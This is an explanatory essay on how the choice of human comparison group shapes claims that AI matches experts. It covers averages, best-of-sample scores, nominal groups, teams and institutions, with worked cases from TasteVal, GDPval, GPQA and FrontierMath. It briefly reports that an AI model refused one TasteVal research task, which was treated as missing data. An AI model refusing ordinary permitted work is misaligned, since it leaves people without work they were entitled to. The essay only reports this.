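# Choosing the human comparison group when claiming that AI matches expert performance

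## What a claim of expert-level performance compares

A human baseline is the score people get on a test, which researchers compare with an AI system's score on the same test. If radiologists who read 200 scans find 80% of the tumours, 80% is the human baseline, and a program that finds 85% beats it. Companies and researchers rely on these baselines whenever they call a system "expert-level" or "superhuman". In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and judged the usual methods too loose and too poorly documented to measure the gap between people and machines reliably.

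In a claim of expert-level performance, "expert" can mean one ordinary professional, the best of fifty, a panel of five, or a hospital with second readers and months of follow-up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, raises the question "compared to which humans?" and defines two levels. Artificial general intelligence roughly equals the median individual on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence exceeds large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks, for example tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. A claim of expert-level performance can refer to almost any comparison group between a median person and a whole research field.

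### The choices inside a human baseline

The people tested for a human baseline determine which claims it can support. To assess how close AI systems come to human cognition in general, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits their purpose but would not support a claim about chemists, because a system could outscore 99% of such adults on a chemistry test and still know less than an ordinary chemistry lecturer. Even "chemist" may be too broad for a test on one branch of the subject. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. If the report describes the baseline as "expert", it also has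 to name the participants' domains of expertise.

Adding participants makes the average more precise, but it also tends to raise the top score, since the best of fifty will usually beat the best of five from the same profession. Researchers also decide whether participants may discuss the problems. If they do, the group produces one joint score that can't be fairly divided among its members, instead of a separate score for each person.

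Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to be tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Equal access to tools is hard to arrange because many AI systems come with their own. Burnell and colleagues advise testing the whole system, tools included, whereas researchers who test people typically restrict what they can use. Time limits are also hard to match, since a model may need minutes where a person needs hours. A specialist who has ten minutes per question and no reference books is not working as they would for a client. Researchers cannot remove all such differences, but they can report them, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires.

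The human score also depends on how researchers summarize the participants' answers. The same answers can produce a mean, a median, a maximum and a combined score, which is the share of problems that at least one participant solved. Labels can obscure which of these the researchers used. "Superforecaster" refers to a person with exceptional talent for predicting events, but according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies set the "superforecaster level" at the pooled predictions of several professional forecasters, not one person's performance.

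### Seven comparators and one invented test

Suppose that five experts take a test of 20 problems, each working alone. They solve 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 problems, an average of 8. Between them, they solve 15 different problems. The same five then work as a team on the same test, with no memory of their first attempt, and solve 12. (A real study would give the team new problems.) An AI system, with one attempt at each problem, solves 11.

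| Comparator | What it is | Human score in the example | The AI, with 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | The mean score of professionals who work alone | 8 | wins |
| Percentile | The score that a stated share of the sample does not exceed | 8 (the median) | wins |
| Best expert | The highest individual score in the sample | 10 | wins |
| Nominal group | People who work separately, and whose results a researcher puts together afterwards | 15 (combined score) | loses |
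| Interacting team | People who work on the same problems together and can talk to each other | 12 | loses |
| Institution | An organisation or research field with its normal division of labour, checking and time | none | no verdict |
| Published record | The best result that a field has published so far | none | no verdict |

The developer of this system could truthfully announce that it outperforms experts, or even that it outperforms the best expert in the sample. A rival could report from the same data that it loses to five experts in a room, and that it solves four problems fewer than the five solved separately. Something close to this happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where an AI model outscored the average human team but not the teams' combined score, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*

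With only 20 problems, chance could also decide some of these contests. The AI finished one problem ahead of the best expert and one behind the team. If it had a 55% chance of getting each problem right, independent of the others, its score would vary between such tests with a standard deviation of about 2.2 problems.

A nominal group is a comparison group whose members never meet. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) explains why researchers would compare a team with such a group. A team has more working hours than one person and more chances that somebody finds the solution, so it may beat one person just because it has more people. A nominal group of the same size has the same hours and the same chances, so anything the team achieves beyond it comes from its members' interaction.

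A team has a weak advantage if it does better than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group of the same size, and a strong advantage if it does better than the best member of that group. The five experts have both, since their team score of 12 exceeds every individual score. Yet they fall three problems short of their combined score. Psychologists call the gap between what a team achieves and what its members could have achieved a process loss. The person with the right answer may have kept quiet, or colleagues may have talked her out of it, or the team may have run out of time. If the team also solved a problem that nobody had solved alone, it must have missed more than three problems that members had solved alone.

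"Best member" is also ambiguous. In the example, the best expert is the one who scored 10, identified after the test. Almaatouq and colleagues instead picked the best member of each nominal group by scores from an earlier round, as a manager might assign work by past performance. In the example, that method might have picked the expert who solved 9, or 7. The member picked in hindsight always scores at least as high as the one picked in advance, and sometimes much higher.

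The combined score favors the experts even more, because they had five attempts at every problem between them and the AI had one. It also reaches 15 only because a grader with the answer key could pick out the right answer wherever the experts disagreed. A client who received the five experts' answers without the key would have 15 solved problems only if she could tell which answers were right.

Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer (2020), in *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question*, doubt how much can be learned about medical diagnosis by comparing nominal with interacting groups. The comparison cannot show whether a difference comes from pressure to conform, the work of coordination or ideas that only emerge in conversation. They add that doctors seldom choose between the two arrangements, because they either practise alone or belong to a clinical team. If an AI system is meant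 for a hospital ward, comparing it with a lone doctor may therefore mean comparing it with a kind of care that no patient there would receive.

The example has no score for the institution or the published record because five people with a test paper are not an organisation. An institution divides work among specialists, employs people to check it and can return to a problem a month later. Genewein and colleagues imagine an extreme institutional baseline made up of tens of thousands of experts. Nobody could measure this baseline, because it is the best that such a group could hypothetically achieve. They also limit the group to the technology of 2010. Without a date, a human baseline would rise as tools improve, and the experts could in principle win by first building a superintelligence and giving it the task.

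A published record is easier to find. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a benchmark of unsolved problems that professional mathematicians have seriously attempted. The human score starts at zero, so an AI system that solves one problem beats the record. How much that means depends on how many mathematicians had tried the problem and for how long.

### Demonstrably correct answers

An answer is demonstrably correct if someone who has it can show others who know the basics of the subject that it is right. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013), a review of research on how groups decide and solve problems, gives four conditions for this, taken from the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis. The group must agree on a system of reasoning, such as algebra, for reaching the answer; the available information must be enough to derive it; at least one member must know the answer and be able and willing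 to demonstrate it; and the others must be able to recognise a correct answer when they are shown one. Few tasks fully meet all four conditions, so Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a matter of degree. It depends on the people as well as the task, since a proof that convinces number theorists may not convince people without their training.

Someone asked for two whole numbers whose sum is 20 and whose product is 91 may need a while to find 7 and 13, but anybody who knows arithmetic can check the answer in seconds, including people who failed to find it. A long proof takes more checking and fewer people can do it, but they can still include people who could not have found the proof themselves.

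A medical diagnosis also has a right answer, but the doctor may be unable to prove it when she makes the diagnosis. If she suspects that a patient with chest pain has a tear in the aorta, she can only argue for that view until a scan comes back, because the information she has is not enough to derive the answer. Levine and Smith make the same point about juries, whose verdict may be correct in some absolute sense even though nobody in the jury room can prove it.

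For some illnesses, the later tests do not settle the diagnosis either. Doctors have long used surgery, with or without a tissue examination, as the reference standard for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. *The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) notes that this standard has known limits and that it is unclear which standard is best. More generally, *TRIAGE* (2026), a work on assessing medical AI, warns that the "ground truth" in clinical tests may reflect imperfect tests, incomplete follow-up or disagreement between the doctors who supplied the labels. These flaws affect the human baseline as much as the AI's score. For example, if a panel's consensus is the answer key, an expert who correctly disagrees with the panel is marked wrong.

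There may be no correct answer when writing an advertisement. Two copywriters can disagree about the best slogan for a soft drink, and neither can prove the other wrong. A sales trial could rank their slogans, but it could not rule out a better one that nobody has written.

Creativity does not explain this. In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people form words from letters and write advertisements. A standard classification treats both as tasks of generating ideas, but interacting teams showed a strong advantage only on the words. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, attributes the difference to how easily a team can check its answers. Everyone can quickly see that a teammate has found a good word, whereas an open-ended task like slogan writing leaves the team uncertain and more prone to conflict.

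The five experts show how a team's gain depends on this property. Suppose that four or five of them solved each of 8 of their 15 problems, and only one solved each of the other 7. If the answers are demonstrable, the single solver can show her colleagues that she is right, and the team can reach 15. Under this rule, which researchers call "truth wins", a group gives the correct answer whenever at least one member has it. If the answers are not demonstrable, she can't prove hers to her colleagues, and Levine and Smith report that groups in this position often side with the majority. A team that settled every problem by majority vote would solve 8, as many as the average expert. The team in the example solved 12, so unless it solved a problem that no member had solved alone, it accepted four of the seven answers that only one member had and missed the other three.

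Discussion can help even when nobody can prove that an answer is right. When Hautz and colleagues compared medical students who diagnosed in pairs with nominal pairs, the real pairs were more accurate. But groups can gain the most where one person with the right answer can convince everyone else. An AI that solves 11 problems beats the five experts if they have to vote but loses to them if they can check each other's answers. In mathematics or programming, therefore, a baseline of single experts can fall well short of what a few of the same experts would achieve together.

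## One expert: the average, a percentile or the best of a sample

The score of a "single expert" depends on which people the researchers test. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has at least three human scores. Specialists answering questions in their own field got 81% right. Doctoral-level experts recruited by OpenAI got 70%. People who held or were working towards doctorates in other fields got 22%, even with incentives to do well, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected these figures for a 2026 project that places people and AI models on one scale.

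Part of the gap between 81% and 22% arises because GPQA's Diamond set contains mostly questions that specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had missed. Even so, the gap shows how much the human score depends on whether specialists answer only questions in their own field. Suppose that each field supplied a third of the questions, and that every specialist got 81% in her own field and 22% in the other two. Each would get 42% on the whole test, and no one would reach 81%. An AI system that scored 60% would then beat every specialist who took the whole test, but lose to the same specialists if they answered only questions in their own fields. Beating the 42% would show that a system knows more science than one scientist does, but not that it knows more chemistry than a chemist.

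### Recruiting, paying and equipping the experts

A study's entry requirements determine which population its experts come from. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on office tasks. It included only people with at least four years in their occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management, and the average participant had 14 years of experience. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well people and AI models choose experiments, used researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each worked on a problem close to their own research. Both groups are probably stronger than the average member of their professions, so a system that loses to them might still beat an ordinary practitioner.

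Pay affects who agrees to take part and how hard they try. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts earned $119 an hour on average, and each was also paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the field before starting. The researchers did not compare pay rates, so nobody knows how much the money added to the scores.

Time limits matter only if people reach them. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed experts 120 hours, and none ran out; the median expert worked for 67 hours. The 40-hour limit on computing time was tighter. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that AI models did best against professionals on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and steadily worse as tasks got longer. A test of only short tasks would have made the same professionals look weaker compared with the models.

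Jaffe and Sherburn gave people and models the internet and the same coding agent, an AI system that wrote and ran the code for their experiments. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the baseline measures their judgement without AI help on those tasks, which may differ from how these researchers now work. The experts also had to get used to giving instructions through the agent. An automatic monitor sent back about 5.6 experiment descriptions per run from the best experts, compared with 0.5 from the leading model, and most of the rejected human descriptions left out necessary details. The rejection rate across all experts fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing time. Because rejections used no computing time, Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back.

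### Why the best score rises with the sample

Adding people to a sample raises its expected best score, even if every new participant comes from the same population, but does not systematically raise its average or median. The size of the rise in the expected best score can be calculated.

Suppose a profession's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. About 84% of the profession would score below 70. The chance that three randomly chosen members all score below 70 is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60%. For ten members it is 18%, and for 24 it is less than 2%. In general, if a share *F* of the profession scores below some mark, the chance that the best of *n* randomly chosen members also scores below it is *F* to the power *n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. The expected best score is the average of the best scores across all possible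 samples of size *n*.

| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score | Share of the profession that the best person outscores, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 68.5 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 | 91% |
| 24 | 1.95 | 79.5 | 96% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.1 | 99% |

An AI system that scores 72 would probably beat the best of three people and lose to the best of ten from the same profession. The last column equals *n*/(*n* + 1) for any continuous distribution of scores, while the two middle columns depend on scores following a bell curve.

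Stricter recruitment can raise the top score as much as a larger sample does. The expected best score among 24 people is 1.1 standard deviations above the expected best among three. Three people from a group whose average is 1.1 standard deviations higher should therefore produce about the same top score as 24 people from the original group, if scores in both groups are equally spread out. "The best expert we tested" means little unless readers know how many experts the researchers tested and how they chose them.

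Even if an AI beats everyone in a small sample, many people outside the sample could still outscore it. If 12% of a profession could outscore the AI, a random sample of 24 would include none of them about 5% of the time. So by the usual 95% standard, a system that beats all 24 might still lose to as many as 12% of the profession. If it beats everyone in a sample of three, it might still lose to as many as 63%.

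### Picking the best person afterwards or in advance

A high score reflects skill and luck, such as a question about something the person happened to have read the week before. The top scorer in a sample has usually been lucky as well as skilled, and the luck will not carry over to the next test.

Suppose ten people from the same imaginary profession take the test, and 60% of the variance in their scores comes from lasting differences in skill and the rest from luck. The top scorer is expected to get 75.4, 15.4 points above the mean. On a second test of equal difficulty, the same person should keep about 60% of that lead and score 69.2. The AI, which scored 72, would therefore lose to the best person if researchers picked them after the test, but beat the person they would have picked in advance using an earlier test.

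An employer can hire the candidate with the best record, but she can't know in advance who will have the best week. When the claim is about whether a system could replace a particular expert, it is therefore fairer to compare the system with an expert named in advance. The best score picked afterwards is better evidence of what people in the sample were able to do at all.

Developers can also pick the AI's best result after testing. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra carried a disclaimer that the scores were "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers. If a developer runs a test at several settings and reports the highest score, that score includes any luck in that run. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to choose the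 setting before the test or give the human experts several attempts too.

Median human performance does not systematically improve as more people from the same population are tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 abstract environments that come without instructions, so participants have to work out the rules by experimenting. Its operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels, according to a 2026 report on the news site EconoTimes. But this result only compares Astra with a person in the middle of the sample, and it comes from the setup in which Astra scored 99.9%, not the one in which it scored 62.7%.

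### TasteVal: the best of about three specialists

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure judgement about experiments separately from the ability to write code. Each of their eight tasks sets a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The participant, either a person or a model, describes an experiment, a coding agent runs it on a single graphics processor, and the participant reads the report and decides what to try next. The run ends after 40 hours of computing time, and its final result is a score on data the participant has never seen.

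Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs by finding when the stronger one first reached the weaker one's final score. If an expert ends a 40-hour run with a score that a model reached after 20 hours, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Each of the 24 experts made one attempt at one of the eight tasks, so each task had three attempts on average and at least two. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt at each task as the baseline. If experts' results follow a bell curve, this baseline lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the average matched specialist, rather than the 1.95 that "the best of 24" would suggest. The baseline also combines the results of eight different people, whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

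Opus 5.5 made six attempts at each task, and its multiplier is an average over them. This gave the experts an advantage, because the model's average run was compared with a person's selected run. The model refused one task, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data. When they rescored everyone on the other seven tasks, the multiplier hardly changed, at 2.25.

The figure of 2.3 is partly indirect, because once a model passes the experts' best score, comparing it with them shows only how quickly it reached that score, not how far it went beyond. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared Opus 5.5 with the best runs of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converted the result into human units using models that they could measure against both. The final scores needed no conversion, and Opus 5.5 got 14% further than the best expert from a deliberately weak starting solution (confidence interval 1%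 to 31%). A slightly stronger expert on each task could have erased that lead, and ten attempts per task would probably have included one by such an expert.

The tasks also suit AI models because every submission gets a quick and reliable score. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, as often happens in real research, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never tried this variant, so they might have done worse on it too. The comparison understates the model on cost, since an average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The experts' budget would have paid for about 30 more runs by the model or for much more reasoning.

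TasteVal supports the claim that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than the best of about three well-matched specialists, on problems that somebody else has chosen and a program can score. That is a stronger result than beating an average specialist, but it does not show that the model would beat the best of 24 specialists in the same subfield. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether the model is good at deciding which problems deserve attention.

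### GDPval: one professional's piece of work

The human baseline in GDPval is one deliverable per task, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Patwardhan and colleagues covered 44 occupations, from film editors to estate agents. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a deliverable for each. Other members of the same occupation graded the results for 220 of the tasks, which take a professional almost seven hours on average. Each grader saw the task, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. A comparison took over an hour. Each model made three attempts per task, and three graders judged each attempt.

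In the original 2025 GDPval results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That model was Claude Opus 4.1. On the same measure, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it launched Astra, as EconoTimes noted. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks newer models on its own version of the test, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866 Elo points. Elo ratings are based on the results of contests between competitors. You can't tell from a rating of 1866 alone how often the model beats a professional.

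The share of ties affects what score counts as parity. Epoch AI points out that the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties. If a model and a professional were equally good and graders called a fifth of the comparisons a tie, the model would win 40% and tie 20%, for a combined rate of 60%. Parity on the combined measure is therefore above 50% whenever there are ties, although 84.9% would be well above parity unless ties were very common.

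Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new graders to look again at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the new graders favoured the model's work in 23% of their ratings. The blinding was also imperfect, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

GDPval compares the AI with one professional, so the win rate would fall if graders compared it with the best of several. If GPT-5.5 matches or beats a randomly chosen professional 84.9% of the time, and its chance is the same on every task, it would match or beat all of three professionals about 61% of the time (0.849³), all of five 44% of the time and all of ten only 19% of the time, so it would lose most contests against the best of ten. These percentages would be somewhat higher if the model is much better at some tasks than at others, because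 its losses would then cluster on the same tasks. Nobody has run this comparison on GDPval.

GDPval's tasks are also better specified than most professional work. Each request contains the full context, and the tasks don't require phoning a client, using a firm's private software or finding out what the boss really wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A win rate also treats all losses alike. Graders rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. GDPval supports the claim that a model's work on well-specified computer tasks is usually as good as one experienced professional's. It does not show that the model could do the professional's job, and it provides little evidence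 about how the model compares with the best people in the occupation.

### Human groups and AI models on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used existing human scores instead of recruiting participants. It started from a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed, which is closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method uses a large table of results to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The lab added groups of people to the table as if they were models.

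| Group | Position on the scale | One of the human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Online crowd workers, 34.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | One doctoral student in computer science, 40% on MATH, a set of competition problems |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Specialists, 81% on GPQA Diamond |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams with 40 members in all, 35% between them on FrontierMath |
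| Top performer | 4.53 | One triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 90% on MATH |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the level of the domain expert, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the database, scored 2.81. The lab concluded that AI models had passed domain experts on technical and scientific benchmarks in 2025 and would reach top performers around October 2027. These standings are already out of date. The lab counted FrontierMath among its hardest benchmarks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the most difficult section.

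The human positions are based on only two to four scores for most groups. The technical benchmarks have two scores for "top performer", one from the medallist and one from the top player on a benchmark called GeoBench. Both people are the best of an unknown and probably very large number, which would put them far above an ordinary expert on any test. The distance between 2.54 and 4.53 therefore depends heavily on how many people these two had to beat.

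The scale also changes with the choice of benchmarks. The lab left out 8 of its 38 benchmarks, such as tests of common sense, because they are easy for people and have been hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The crowd workers had mostly taken the common-sense tests, where they did well, while the experts had taken hard science exams. Positions on the scale measure how difficult tasks are for AI models, which differs from how difficult they are for people.

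One reader objected that average people and domain experts are still employable, so AI cannot have passed them in any ordinary sense. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and had scored lower than the leading models. It had already called the benchmarks "simplified proxies, not direct measures of real-world professional competence", because they leave out ambiguity, social context and long tasks in which people revise their earlier work. On that reading, "domain expert level" means scoring as well as specialists on closed questions, which is a much narrower claim than the name suggests.

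The lab's committee scores 0.43 points higher than its single expert, but that gap is hard to interpret because one of the committee's scores, 79.6% on a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. That rate does not measure what they could achieve by pooling their work.

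## Several people working separately: the gain from more attempts

When several experts attempt the same problem separately, the chance that at least one solves it is higher than any individual's chance. If their successes are independent, a short formula gives the size of the gain. Researchers can use this formula to judge whether a team gained anything from working together and how far a combined score may exceed one person's score.

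Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen person solves a problem in the time allowed. That person fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If *k* people work without influencing each other, all of them fail with a chance of (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. In every other case at least one person succeeds, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one person in ten can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one person in a group solves it is 19% for two people, 34% for four and 65% for ten. The chance grows more slowly than the size of the group because sometimes more than one person solves the puzzle, and the extra solutions add nothing.

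Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to predict the results of groups whose members do talk to each other. They assumed that "truth wins", meaning that a group solves a problem whenever at least one member can solve it. Under this assumption, conversation neither helps nor hurts, and the group's only advantage is that it has more people. Hoppe's doctoral thesis, *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* (1962), tested the formula and used its result as a baseline for judging whether conversation had helped or hindered a real group.

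### Shaw's puzzles

Lorge and Solomon re-examined an experiment that social scientists often cited as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to the students of a social psychology class. Five groups of four worked together, and the other 21 students worked alone. In the first puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her own husband is there. The second is the similar problem of three missionaries and three cannibals. The third is the Tower of Hanoi, in which three discs must be moved from one place to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

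The groups solved 8 of their 15 puzzles (53%), while the individuals solved 5 of 63 (8%). Shaw thought the groups did better because their members could reject each other's bad suggestions and catch errors.

| Puzzle | Solved alone | Solved by groups of four | Predicted by the formula | Predicted by the two-stage model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% | 61% |
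| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% | 61% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% | 42% |

For the husbands and wives puzzle, *p* is 3/21, so each student has an 18/21 chance of failing. The chance that four students all fail is (18/21)⁴, or 54%, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups will succeed. Groups solved this puzzle 60% of the time and individuals 14%, and most of that gap can be explained without any benefit from conversation. Chance could easily explain the rest. Lorge and Solomon calculated that if their formula were true, groups would exceed its prediction by a larger margin than the one observed about 38% of the time. For the Tower of Hanoi, where the formula predicted 33% and the groups reached 40%, the corresponding figure was about 43%.

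These comparisons are weak evidence that talking had no effect, because there were only five groups. If three of five groups succeed, the true success rate for such groups could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The experiment could not have detected a moderate benefit or harm from talking.

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle is harder to explain. No student solved it alone, so the formula predicts that no group will solve it, but three did. Lorge and Solomon rejected the formula for this puzzle. But a sample of 21 students can contain no solvers by chance, even if some people can solve the puzzle. If one student in ten could solve it, a sample of 21 would contain no solver about 11% of the time, and the formula would predict success for 34% of groups, not 0%.

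### How a group can solve what no member can

In all three puzzles the groups did somewhat better than the formula predicted. Lorge and Solomon proposed a second model that could explain this, in which a puzzle has two stages and some people can manage only one of them. In the puzzle of the husbands and wives, the solver first has to realise that the boat should carry just one couple, although it has room for three people. The rest is repetition. A student who has the insight but later loses track, and another who works carefully but would never have had the insight, both fail alone but can succeed together.

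Lorge and Solomon illustrated the model with 15% of students able to do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. In a group of four, the chance that nobody can do the first stage is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance for the second stage is the same. Adding the two figures counts twice the 9% of groups in which nobody can do either stage, so 39% of groups lack at least one stage and 61% succeed. If a group needed one member who could do the whole puzzle, only 48% would succeed. In the other 13%, no member can do both stages, but one can do the first and another the second.

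Shaw's records of her students' errors fit this account. Thirteen of the 21 individuals went wrong on the first move of the husbands' puzzle, and none of the five groups did. By the formula, a group of four has an 85% chance of including someone who gets the first move right, and there is a 45% chance that all five groups would include such a person. Each group probably had a member who saw the right first move, and the others accepted it.

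However, the numbers in the last column of the table are much less impressive than they look. Lorge and Solomon knew only roughly how many students could solve a whole puzzle, and they chose the other percentages so that the model would reproduce the groups' results. When they assumed that 30% of students could do only the first stage and 30% only the second, the same model predicted 92%, and they set that aside as psychologically implausible. For the missionaries and cannibals, they assumed that 20% of students could solve the puzzle alone, a figure they worked out backwards from the groups' success. If that were true, the chance that none of 21 students would solve it would be less than 1%. They suggested measuring the missing percentages by telling the people who had failed at the first stage how to do it and counting how many could then finish.

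Lorge and Solomon suggested that the groups may also have done better because they learned more from one puzzle to the next, since everybody attempted the three in the same order. Two of the five groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, while no individual solved more than one. If a few very able students had been responsible for the successful groups' results, some of the 21 students who worked alone should have solved two or three puzzles as well.

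Hoppe tested the formula with pairs and groups of three. For memorising eight nonsense words, the formula predicted the pairs' results well and slightly overestimated those of the groups of three. For a difficult logic puzzle, it was accurate for the groups of three but greatly overestimated the pairs' results, because one person tended to dominate the pair whether or not that person was good at the puzzle. Hoppe found no sign in either experiment that conversation had raised a group above the formula's prediction.

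Members of a nominal group cannot share partial solutions, so the formula, applied to complete solutions, describes them better than it describes a real team. It should work best when a test asks for single answers and the grader has the answer key.

### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, whose problems range from advanced undergraduate level to ones that challenge mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced it for 30 March. About forty people took part, some of them outstanding undergraduates and others specialists who had a doctorate or were working towards one. Epoch AI divided them into eight teams of four or five and gave every team the same 23 problems and 4.5 hours. The teams could search the internet and write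 code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Everyone received $150, and the best teams won prizes of up to $1,000.

Seven problems were "general" problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI had chosen to suit the specialists attending. An advanced problem earned two points and a general one earned one, and a team got an extra point for each area in which it solved at least one problem. This scoring was meant to keep teams from spending the whole afternoon on the easier questions. The percentages Epoch AI reported are based on the number of problems solved, not on points.

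| Result | Share of the 23 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model | 22% | 5 |
| Combined score of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

Most teams solved three to six of the problems (13% to 26%). The AI model solved about half a problem more than the average team and one fewer than the best. Because there were so few problems, Epoch AI considered the model and the average team roughly equal. All five problems the model solved were among the eight that at least one team had solved, so it solved none that all forty people had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

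Epoch AI doubted that either 19% or 35% was the right human baseline. The 19% average is probably too low, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced areas, and most teams were about half undergraduates. A team without a topologist had little chance on the topology problems, however good its members were at number theory, whereas a mathematics department could have asked a topologist for help.

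The combined score has the opposite fault. Epoch AI compared it to "pass@8", a score that allows eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one attempt (pass@1). The comparison is exact only for problems on which every team had the right specialist. On a topology problem that only two teams could seriously attempt, the humans had two attempts, not eight. Epoch AI settled on a range of about 20% to 30% for human performance on these 23 problems, which puts the model level with the humans or slightly behind them.

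The teams may also have run out of time. Survey respondents spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. A team attempting every question had less than 12 minutes for each, unless its members divided the questions. Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time.

### From 23 problems to the whole benchmark

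The competition had a larger share of hard problems than the full FrontierMath benchmark, which had three tiers of difficulty at the time. The hardest tier made up 70% of the competition's problems, compared with 40% of the benchmark, and the middle tier made up 13%, compared with 40%. Epoch AI therefore calculated a score for each tier and weighted it by the tier's share of the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the combined score from 35% to 52%.

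Epoch AI was unsure whether this adjustment was accurate, because it gave the model too high a score. The same weighting raised o4-mini-medium's score from 22% to about 37%, but the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI suspected that the easier problems in the competition were easy even for their tiers. If the adjustment inflated the human scores in the same proportion, the average team's score would be about 15% and the combined score about 27%. Nobody knows whether it did, because no human team has attempted the full benchmark.

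The weighting also makes 40% of the adjusted score depend on only three middle-tier problems (13% of the 23). Solving one more or one fewer of them would change a team's adjusted score by 13 points.

Even so, Epoch AI put the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath "somewhere between 30-50%". The ends of that range are roughly the two adjusted scores, so the estimate has the same weakness that Epoch AI had identified in the adjustment. The 19% and 35% are measured scores, though they cover only 23 problems and one afternoon.

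### Why eight teams covered so little

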